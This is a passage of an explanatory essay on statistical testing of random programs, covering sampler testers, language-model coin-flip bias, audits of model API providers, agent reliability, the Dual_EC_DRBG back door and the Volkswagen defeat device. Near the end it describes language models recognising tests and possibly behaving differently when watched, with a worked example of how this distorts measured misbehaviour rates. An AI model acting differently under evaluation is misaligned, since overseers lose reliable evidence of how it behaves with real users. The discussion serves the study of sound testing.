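Every run count here assumes that the runs are independent and that the program's probabilities stay the same. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, reports the result ten times and then tosses again. A series of 3,860 outputs contains only 386 tosses, so a tester who counts every output will calculate an interval about a third as wide as it should be. The coincidence test would err in the opposite direction, because repeated outputs create extra matches and could lead it to reject a program whose long-run frequencies are exactly right.

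Changes in a program's probabilities can cancel out over a test. For example, a die that favours sixes in the first half of a series of rolls and avoids them in the second may still give exactly the right share of sixes overall. Comparing the two halves would reveal this, but no comparison within a test can reveal a change that begins after the test ends, as when a program behaves differently while someone is testing it. Butler and Finelli observe that if the chance of failure varies during a flight, the tester has to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing.

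The inputs must also resemble those the program will receive in use. If a classifier mislabels 1% of wolves and 30% of huskies, its error rate is about 1.6% on pictures in which one animal in 50 is a husky and the rest are wolves, but 30% at a husky kennel. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that no one knew how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another.

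An update also restarts the count, unless the tester has reason to think that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If a company replaces its model every month, a tester who runs it once a second can complete about 2.6 million runs on each version. If none of them fail, the tester can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 880,000.

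## Tests of real samplers and language models

Some programs only draw at random from a very large set. Engineers who test computer chips, for example, can write the rules for valid inputs as a logical formula with true-or-false variables. A program called a *constrained sampler* then picks one of the formula's solutions at random, usually with the same probability for each. Some formulas have around 2⁹⁰ solutions. A tester who only observed outputs would need on the order of 2⁴⁵ runs, or 35 trillion, to check that the solutions are all equally likely to be picked.

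### Making a sampler choose between two solutions

Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, avoid this problem with *conditional sampling*, which makes the program choose from a small subset of its outputs. Their tester, Barbarik, takes one solution from the sampler under test and another from a slower sampler known to be uniform. It rewrites the formula so that only these two solutions remain, runs the sampler on the new formula many times and counts how often it picks each. A uniform sampler should pick each about half the time. The solution taken from a biased sampler tends to be one it favours, so the sampler will often pick that solution more than half the time. Barbarik repeats the test with many pairs, rejecting the sampler at the first lopsided count and accepting it if there are none.

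Counting matching outputs takes about 10,000 runs to expose a sampler that never gives half of a million equally likely solutions. Barbarik's approach pairs a solution from a uniform sampler with one from the sampler being tested, which then chooses between the two repeatedly. Half the time, the uniform sampler's solution is one that the faulty sampler never gives, so the faulty sampler picks its own solution on every run. A fair sampler would do that 20 times in a row only about once in a million series. Ten pairs include at least one missing solution in all but one case in 1,024, so about 210 runs are enough. The number would be the same for 2⁹⁰ solutions.

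Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas. UniGen2, which is mathematically guaranteed to produce nearly uniform outputs, passed on all 101, after 1,729,750 runs per formula. SearchTreeSampler and QuickSampler, which have only weaker guarantees, failed on all 101, after at most 250 runs per formula. An earlier comparison did not distinguish the three samplers, even with tens of thousands of outputs from each.

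Passing is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. With the settings Chakraborty and Meel chose, Barbarik has at least a 90% chance of rejecting a sampler whose total variation distance from uniform is 0.45 or more. It may also reject samplers closer to uniform, but this isn't guaranteed. The 90% guarantee also assumes that the sampler chooses between the two solutions in the rewritten formula as it would in the original. Barbarik randomises part of the rewriting to make the new formula hard to recognise, but nobody knows how to check the assumption for a particular sampler. Chakraborty and Meel take the many rejections as support for the assumption. This is reasonable for the samplers that failed, but the rejections are little evidence that the assumption holds for a sampler that passed.

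### A sampler tuned to pass

The same two researchers and two colleagues later built CMSGen, a fast sampler with no guarantee, by adjusting its settings until it passed all of Barbarik's tests. CMSGen searches for solutions by trial and error and restarts after 100 dead ends. In *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers*, Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) suspected that these restarts would make it miss solutions that take a long search to find.

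Their new tester, ScalBarbarik, also reduces the formula to two solutions, but it attaches a hard puzzle to one and an easy puzzle to the other. Both puzzles have the same number of answers, so a uniform sampler should still pick each solution half the time. The hard puzzle, whose difficulty the tester can set, requires partly reversing the cryptographic function SHA-1. The table shows how many of the 50 formulas each sampler passed on.

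| Difficulty | QuickSampler | CMSGen | UniGen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 0 | 41 | 50 |
| 12 | 0 | 19 | 50 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

When Soos and colleagues let CMSGen reach 500 dead ends before restarting, it did not fail on all 50 formulas until the difficulty reached 22. The change improved CMSGen's results but slowed its sampling. UniGen3, the successor to UniGen2, still passed every time.

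At difficulty 10, CMSGen's results are indistinguishable from those of a sampler with a proven guarantee. CMSGen's developers had used the test as a guide, so passing it showed mainly that they had followed it well. CMSGen may still be good enough for someone whose formulas contain no such puzzles, but they would need to test it on formulas like their own.

### Unequal targets and everyday random functions

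Barbarik handles only targets in which all solutions are equally likely. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended the method to targets with unequal probabilities. For example, if one solution should be three times as likely as another, the sampler should choose it three-quarters of the time when only those two remain. Their tester, Barbarik2, accepted a weighted version of UniGen on all 35 formulas that the sampler could handle. It rejected a weighted QuickSampler on 68 of 72 formulas and a weighted SearchTreeSampler on 62 of them.

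The settings guaranteed an 80% chance of rejection only for a total variation distance of at least 0.8, a very large fault, but the tester is stricter in practice. When the two solutions should be equally likely and a sampler picks its own solution more than about 58% of the time, the tester rejects it.

Barbarik2 can need an enormous number of runs if some solutions should be far more likely than others. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) reduced the worst case to roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Its version needed at least 450 times fewer outputs from one sampler and 10 times fewer from another. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) added an estimate of the distance itself, so users can apply their own tolerance instead of accepting the tester's verdict.

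Lachesis, the newest tester in this line, checks the kind of random functions that programmers use every day. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) restricts a function's output by limiting the range of the random number that the function computes it from. Suppose a function simulates how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. It draws a number U between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if U is at most 0.5, 2 if U is between 0.5 and 0.75, 3 if U is between 0.75 and 0.875, and so on. To make it choose between 2 and 3, the tester draws U from the range 0.5 to 0.875. The function should then return 2 twice as often as 3.

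Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote samplers modelled on those in NumPy, a popular numerical library, and changed some of the constants by hand. Lachesis rejected the faulty versions at almost all the settings they tried, and accepted the correct versions and those with harmless changes. It was on average over 1,000 times faster than an earlier tester. The faults were planted, and real programming mistakes may look different. The tester must also be able to edit the code, so the method does not work for black-box programs. It also assumes that U is uniform.

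Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that calculating the exact output distribution of a random program is intractable in general, even when its code is available. Hidden code is therefore only one reason to judge programs by their runs.

### Language models as coins and dice

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that language models show a large bias when asked to flip a coin or roll a die, even though they can give the correct target probabilities. The software around a model already draws each token at random, so to simulate a fair coin the model only has to assign "heads" and "tails" a probability of 1/2 each. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Van Koevering and Kleinberg that models reproduce human biases in coin flipping and often amplify them.

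A language model's correct description of a fair coin is no evidence that it samples correctly. The description depends on the probabilities of the tokens in "50%", while a simulated flip depends on the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and training may have shaped these quite differently.

The bias also depends on the temperature setting. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the probability of heads rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At temperature 0, the model always outputs heads. The results of a coin-flip test therefore mean little unless the tester reports the temperature.

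*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested whether models follow a bias stated in the prompt as the percentage of coin flips that land heads or of die rolls that show a certain face. For dice, the researchers measured the total variation distance from the stated distribution, averaged over 50 prompts. Models trained only to continue text generally did better than versions further trained to follow instructions. The models without instruction training came closest when the stated bias was 50% to 60% and did worse with stronger biases. Some instruction-trained models improved as the bias rose, while others hardly changed. A model whose output doesn't depend on the stated number can still match one target by chance, so a tester should try several targets.

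Each flip should also come from a separate run. If a model writes 20 flips in one answer, the later flips can depend on the earlier ones. For example, a list that strictly alternates between heads and tails has perfect frequencies but is useless as a random sequence.

*Enough Coin Flips* found that, with enough example flips in the prompt, models update their predictions much as Bayes' theorem requires. Such examples are useful for imitating a coin that someone has already tossed many times. They are less suitable for producing an exact target distribution, because a model that learns from 100 tosses of a fair coin will also learn from any chance surplus of heads.

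*Flipping Against All Odds* reduced the bias by adapting *rejection sampling*, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose a fair coin supplies the candidates, but heads should have a probability of 0.3. Rejection sampling keeps every tail and keeps each head with probability 3/7. On average, 70 candidates then leave 35 tails and 15 heads, so 30% of the results are heads. In the adapted version, the prompt describes the target distribution and the candidate in words, and the model accepts or rejects the candidate.

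One reason this helps may be that an error in the model's decisions causes a smaller error in the final result. If the model keeps half of the heads instead of three-sevenths, its decisions are off by about seven percentage points, but the final share of heads is 33.3% instead of 30%. For a fair coin, the model only has to keep every candidate, and all the randomness comes from the source of the candidates. If a model can run code, calling an ordinary random number generator is even easier.

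### Comparing a service with a reference model

For written answers, a tester can compare a program's outputs with another program's outputs instead of a list of target probabilities. This is useful when several companies offer access to the same model, because a company can save money by *quantizing* the model, or storing its numbers less precisely. Quantizing changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, and customers may not know about it.

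Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect such changes with a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then computes

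D = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

For example, suppose the reference is a fair coin and the service is a coin that shows heads 80% of the time. Two reference tosses match with probability 0.5, two service tosses with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.5, so D is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both coins were fair, D would be 0. Because D also varies by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If the original D is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two distributions probably differ.

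In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantization (reduced numerical precision) and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a milder reduction in precision that many services use openly, and the researchers chose to accept that version of the model too.

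Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave a different distribution of outputs from Meta's versions, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. The false alarm rate was set at 1%, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 services.

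Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, a model from another company. But D does not measure quality. On a set of programming tasks, it was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy, partly because two versions can fail in different ways. A difference also does not show that a company intended to deceive anyone, since a software error could cause it.

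The 20 services that passed may still have differed from the original, because the test misses some changes. It also cannot detect differences that lie only in which characters occur together, because counting matches position by position amounts to comparing how often each character occurs at each position. Suppose the comparison is by word, and one service answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, while another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. D is 0, although the two never give the same answer. Real alterations rarely leave these frequencies exactly unchanged, and the simulations suggest that the test detects many of them.

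### Auditing a provider that may cheat

Later work considers providers that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that benchmark scores are a poor way to expose a quantized model, because they can be close to the original's and auditors can rarely repeat the tests often enough to detect the difference. A provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, every gap in the output probabilities shrinks to a tenth, and D, which adds up the squared gaps, shrinks to a hundredth.

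A provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims for a test that needs few queries and does not stand out. In a rank test, suppose the tester collects 99 answers from the genuine model and one from the service, all to the same prompt, and sorts all 100 by a numerical score. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. Over many prompts, a tendency towards certain places reveals a substitution. The tester needs a copy of the genuine model, so the paper covers only models with published weights.

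*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer access to well-known models. The researchers compared the outputs of eight model configurations from three providers with those of the official services on four sets of questions. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 had different output distributions from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. A separate method, which identifies models by characteristic features of their answers, gave broadly similar results.

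That agreement matters because the false alarm rate was 5%. If the researchers ran all 32 possible comparisons, they should expect one or two false alarms even from honest providers. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the outputs that the researchers sampled.

### Different answers at temperature zero

An honest service running the right model can still give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines attributes this to changes in how many requests a server processes together. It asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". More differences followed, and the most common answer appeared only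 78 times.

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only where two tokens are almost equally probable. But the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the effect especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. An early change can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect the accuracy of the final answers.

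Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. Standard software may split up a sum to save time, for example dividing 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 when the server has few requests and into fewer parts when it is busy. The new routines fix the size of the parts, for example at 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a separate trial with a smaller model.

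Identical answers can still be wrong. If the model's most probable token had placed Feynman's birth in Boston, the new routines would have repeated the mistake 1,000 times. The original variation at that point was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true.

Once outputs are repeatable, a tester has to vary the prompts to learn anything from further runs, but audits become much easier. If a service and a reference copy use the same hardware and software, including the new routines, a single differing token at temperature zero shows that something has changed.

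### Agents that have to succeed every time

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing settings on a computer or filling in a spreadsheet. Two common measures summarise repeated attempts at the same task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

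pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

With a 90% success rate, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, while a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day is better served by pass^k.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

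Estimating pass^k from a few runs by raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high a result on average. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine out of ten attempts at a task. This method estimates pass^8 as 0.9⁸, or 43%. A better method is to count the ways to choose eight of the ten attempts. Only nine of the 45 ways leave out the failure, which gives an estimate of 20%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, which operates a desktop computer using OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks and in all ten on about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, the 78% figure would imply a success rate of 14% per attempt, and practically no task would have had ten successes. Even when the agent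 succeeds in all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that task is about 26%.

The paper attributes the inconsistency to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour. Ambiguity differs from the other two because the fix belongs in the specification. For example, an agent told to save a file, but not where, may choose a different folder each time, and the checking software may accept only one.

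*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from success. *Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task end the same way, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. *Trajectory consistency* compares how often the agent takes each action, and in what order, across attempts. *Resource consistency* measures how much the time and cost vary. Two agents with the same pass^8 can differ in trajectory and resource consistency. One may follow the same steps every time, while the other takes different steps on each run, which makes it harder for an auditor to check that it has followed the rules.

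Agent tasks have outcomes that a checker can mark as successes, so these measures test a different case from the simulated die. For an agent, the natural target is a success probability of 1. Pass^k is then the chance of passing Genco and Primiero's check with k runs and a tolerance of 0. Setting the target at the agent's usual 90% instead, with a tolerance of 0.05, would wrongly fail an agent that improved until it succeeded every time.

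## Programs with the right frequencies that should not be trusted

A classifier receives 500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. It labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". Half of its labels are "cat" and half are "dog", matching the collection, so it passes a frequency check with a tolerance of 0 even though every label is wrong.

The natural reply is to compare frequencies separately for each kind of input. For pictures of cats, the target should give "cat" a probability of 1, but the observed frequency is 0, so the classifier fails by the largest possible margin. Genco and Primiero come close to this reply when they write that it would be worrying if a program's output frequencies did not correlate with its inputs. But correlation isn't enough, because the swapped labels correlate with the pictures as strongly as correct labels would. The target also has to specify which output belongs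 to which input.

Checking frequencies separately for each kind of input can still miss errors if the kinds are too broad. Suppose 1,000 patients have a cough and 100 of them have pneumonia. A program that reports pneumonia for a random tenth of the patients has the right frequency for people with a cough, but on average it finds only 10 of the 100 pneumonia cases and raises 90 false alarms. To detect these errors, the tester has to count how often each answer occurs with each true diagnosis. For any task with a right answer, a frequency check repaired in this way is an ordinary test of accuracy.

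### A coin that alternates

A simulated coin has no right answer on any toss, so its faults need a different remedy. A program that alternates between heads and tails still passes as a fair coin, with a tolerance of 0, after any even number of tosses. In the Trust? calculus, copies of a program run independently, which rules out this alternation, but real programs can store their last output.

The harm depends on how the program is used. If a hospital uses it to assign patients to two drugs, the groups will be equal in size, but a doctor who has seen the last assignment knows the next one and can choose which patient to enrol. In a betting game, a player who has noticed the pattern can win every time.

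The tester can catch this program by looking at sequences. If each toss is paired with the one after it, a fair coin gives heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails about equally often, but the alternating coin never gives two heads or two tails in a row. A program that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails passes this test, but it never gives three heads in a row. Some repeating program can pass the test at any sequence length, because for every length k there is a cycle of 2ᵏ tosses in which each possible sequence of k tosses occurs exactly once, counting those that run from the end of the cycle back to its start. For k = 20, the cycle has just over a million tosses. A program that repeats it has perfect frequencies for every sequence of up to 20 tosses, but anyone with a copy of the cycle can predict it.

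The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 15 statistical tests for random number generators, including tests of simple frequencies, unbroken runs of the same digit and short patterns. Saarinen points out in *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that very weak generators pass them. One of these, which NIST's own document describes, outputs numbers of 512 binary digits, and the last digit of each number strictly alternates between 0 and 1. These last digits are predictable, but 511 other digits separate each one from the next.

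Saarinen adds that standard cryptographic algorithms pass the tests even without a secret starting value. Without that secret, anyone who knows the algorithm can compute every output. In April 2022, NIST (2022) announced that it would revise the document and reject the use of these tests for assessing cryptographic generators.

### A generator with a hidden relation

Cryptographic programs use random numbers as secret keys, so outsiders must not be able to predict them. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised for cryptography in 2006, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes intercepting communications. Its two public constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. Adding two of these points gives a third, and sP means the sum of s copies of P. A computer can calculate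 sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover s from P and sP when the numbers are as large as those in Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step, it outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without its first 16 bits, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

At a conference in August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, showed what someone could do with a number e such that P = eQ. Given one output, the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits. About half of them fit a point on the curve, and one of these points is sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

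e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute all later outputs. The attacker rules out wrong candidates by comparing the output each would produce with the digits that follow. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough in every experiment. By calculation, at least one wrong candidate should survive the comparison in about four attacks out of ten, so an attacker would sometimes need a byte or two more.

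People involved in the standard had doubts as early as October 2004, when John Kelsey of NIST asked by email where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces his exchange with Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer. Johnson answered that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone with that private key can easily calculate e. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

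Ferguson reported the attack to a standards committee in 2005, and the NSA replied that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for generating other constants, but it recommended against using them, and its certification rules accepted only the original ones. Kelsey wrote in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that as far as NIST knew, nobody had generated their own constants the way the standard described.

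Under the 2006 version, a program could mix extra data into the secret number before each request, which often defeated the attack. A March 2007 revision made the attack easier by adding another update of the secret number after each request. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the current secret number. Bernstein and colleagues note that a simpler and more efficient change would have given full protection without restoring the back door.

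After the 2007 talk, NIST kept the generator in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator, and RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

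NIST immediately advised against using the generator. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Kelsey (2015) admitted in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that there had been many reasons to reject or modify the generator.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had told NIST that others could choose their own constants. He also said nobody had yet made their own constants and shown that the attack worked in practice, but Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. They replaced the constants in four software libraries and recovered the keys of secure web connections, in most cases in about a second to three hours.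 None of this proves that the NSA kept the secret number for the original Q, but George's account does not explain why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q.

### What testing its outputs could show

Statistical tests could find a fault in Dual_EC_DRBG, but not its most serious one. The fault they could find was a slight bias in the outputs. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Johnson discussed this bias in workshop slides in 2004, and in March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that it was stronger than the slides indicated. Two months later, *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, 2006) described a better way to detect it. Each output is a block of 240 bits that fits about 65,536 points on the curve. Some blocks fit a few more points than others and so come up slightly more often. The generator's output blocks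 therefore fit 65,537 points on average, one more than randomly chosen blocks do.

A single block's total variation distance from the uniform distribution is only about 0.0016, far below a tolerance of 0.05. Even with 4,000 blocks, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko could tell the generator from true randomness only about 55% of the time, and the analysis took two and a half hours. By their figures, reducing both kinds of error to 5% would take about 700,000 blocks and 18 days on the same computer.

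A cryptographer should worry about the bias in Dual_EC_DRBG, but finding it does not reveal the back door. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, studies generators that a saboteur chooses because she knows a secret way to predict them. Such generators can be free of this bias, so its absence does not rule out a back door.

Even unlimited testing could not have settled whether anyone knew the secret number e. Two engineers could arrive at the same Q, one by using a public random procedure and the other by multiplying P by a number that she writes down and keeps. Their generators would have identical constants, so they would give identical outputs forever if they started from the same seed. Yet only the second engineer could predict those outputs. The number e exists in both cases, because the number of points on the curve is prime, and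 the only difference is whether somebody knows it. Neither the outputs nor the code can show that, so users need evidence about how the designers chose Q.

A defender of frequency-based trustworthiness can fairly answer that the generator did roughly what the definition requires. It gave its outputs with nearly the right frequencies, and someone who needed random numbers for a weather simulation could have used it, although it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But a cryptographic specification also requires that outsiders cannot predict the outputs, and no target distribution over the outputs can express this requirement.

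Juniper used the generator in its network equipment with its own Q. According to Paterson (2017), unknown persons appear to have replaced this Q in 2012. He concludes that Juniper had been able to read its customers' encrypted traffic, and that the replacement gave this ability to the intruders instead. A customer who compared output frequencies before and after the change would have had no reason for alarm.

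### Software that recognises the test

In the Volkswagen case, anyone could have measured the cars' emissions, but the official test measured them under the wrong conditions. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides with 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times with 3.0-litre engines.

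The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official procedure, which was the same for every car.

The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University with raising the questions about the cars' emissions that led the regulators to investigate. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted using the software. In November, it told the EPA that the software was also in all its American 3.0-litre diesel models since 2009. In 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to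 three felony counts and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The frequency method assumes that a program has the same output probabilities in use as in testing. If it doesn't, the laboratory measurements can be accurate and still mislead users. More test runs would give a more precise estimate of the probabilities in testing, but the probabilities in use would remain unknown. Genco and Primiero's limit theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to programs whose probabilities are the same in every run.

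Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. By 2026, the newest models could often distinguish a test scenario from an ordinary request, and they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation was probably a test. A tester can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same when it recognises a test, although this does not prove that it behaves differently.

A model that recognises only some tests can still distort the results badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes ordinary use for a test, testers will see misbehaviour in about 2% of their runs. After 10,000 runs, their 95% interval will be about 1.7% to 2.3%, while users experience a rate of 10%.

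The best remedy is to take the sample from actual use. If someone records ordinary runs and only afterwards picks some at random to check, the program cannot adjust its behaviour for those runs. For cars, this means measuring the exhaust on the road. For an AI system, it means reading some of its users' conversations, which raises privacy questions. Checking runs afterwards is also too late to prevent any harm they caused, and a sample may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

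### From a good record to a single output

In several of these cases, the tester combined runs that should have been counted separately, such as runs on pictures of cats and runs on pictures of dogs, or tosses after heads and tosses after tails. A user deciding whether to believe a particular output has the same problem, even if the program has no hidden fault. Suppose a program that classifies moles as harmless or cancerous has the following record.

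| Past cases | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All moles | 9,500 of 10,000 | 95% |
| Small moles | 3,880 of 4,000 | 97% |
| Moles on dark skin | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Small moles on dark skin | 9 of 12 | 75% |

A new patient with a small mole on dark skin belongs to all four classes, and each would justify a different degree of confidence in the program's answer. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class has only 12 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 43% to 95%. If we reject it as too small, we can't use the rule to choose between the class of small moles and the class of moles on dark skin, since neither contains the other.

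The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, including both those that define probabilities as frequencies and those that treat them as degrees of belief. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The program then has a 95% probability of being right given that the picture shows a mole, and an 80% probability given that it shows a mole on dark skin, and the two figures do not conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which figure should guide someone's belief about an individual case.

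A good record can therefore justify 95% confidence in a new answer only if the user knows of no relevant difference between the new case and the earlier ones. The dog trainer who recognised a husky knew of such a difference. For the mole, a cautious doctor would probably give most weight to the 80% figure, because it rests on 500 cases and the small class also supports a figure below 95%.

The problem is much less serious for a fair die with independent throws. Apart from chance variation, sixes are just as frequent after a one, on Tuesdays or when a new player throws. Any class of past throws that the player could choose in advance supports a probability of 1/6 for a six on the next throw, which gives the player a reason to accept or refuse a bet.

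### Trusting a program because of how people made and checked it

If output counts are not enough, the user can look for other evidence that the program is reliable. In 2018, Durán and Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism* for computer simulations. On this view, people can justifiably believe a program's outputs if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the program's inner workings. Durán and Pozzi apply this view to AI and describe three kinds of evidence for reliability.

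One basis for trusting a program is technical. It includes how people designed and coded the program, how they collected the data, and whether their methods of checking the program suit its purpose. Counting outputs is one part of that checking. Another basis is the scientific knowledge that went into the program or its data, such as medical research from reputable journals.

The remaining kind is open debate among experts. Durán and Pozzi describe an AI system that identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution for those patients. The debate narrowed the claim to the people for whom the evidence was better. Counting the system's earlier successes would not have narrowed it in this way.

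Dual_EC_DRBG shows both the value and the weakness of such evidence. A buyer who relied on official standards and certificates would have accepted the generator in 2007, although the debate among independent cryptographers had already given good reason to avoid it, six years before the leaks. Durán and Pozzi consider it an advantage that the different kinds of evidence come from independent sources, but the NSA had designed this generator, helped to write the standard and reportedly paid a company to use it. Certification also did not guarantee that the software worked, since Bernstein and colleagues found that a certified version of the OpenSSL library consistently failed its self-test when set to use Dual_EC_DRBG.

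Durán and Pozzi raise a related objection they call the "tyranny of the few". Users rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the few pieces they do have may influence their judgement too much. It is unclear how many pieces of evidence would be enough.

Their other objection concerns rare but grave failures. A medical AI system might usually agree with cancer specialists but tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy. Computational reliabilism tolerates occasional errors, so the system still counts as reliable. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may continue to rely on it. The answer should depend partly on whether the error was isolated or the first sign that the system fails for a certain type of patient, which doctors cannot tell from the overall error rate. The standard is also low, because a reliable algorithm by definition only has to produce scientifically valuable outputs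 "more often than not", which could mean 51% of the time. That might be enough for suggesting drugs to test, but not for ruling out cancer.

The reference class problem arises here too, and philosophers call this form of it the *generality problem*. The process behind a single diagnosis can be classed as "using this program", "using this program on dark skin" or "using certified medical software". These types of process differ in reliability, and the theory needs a reason for choosing one of them.

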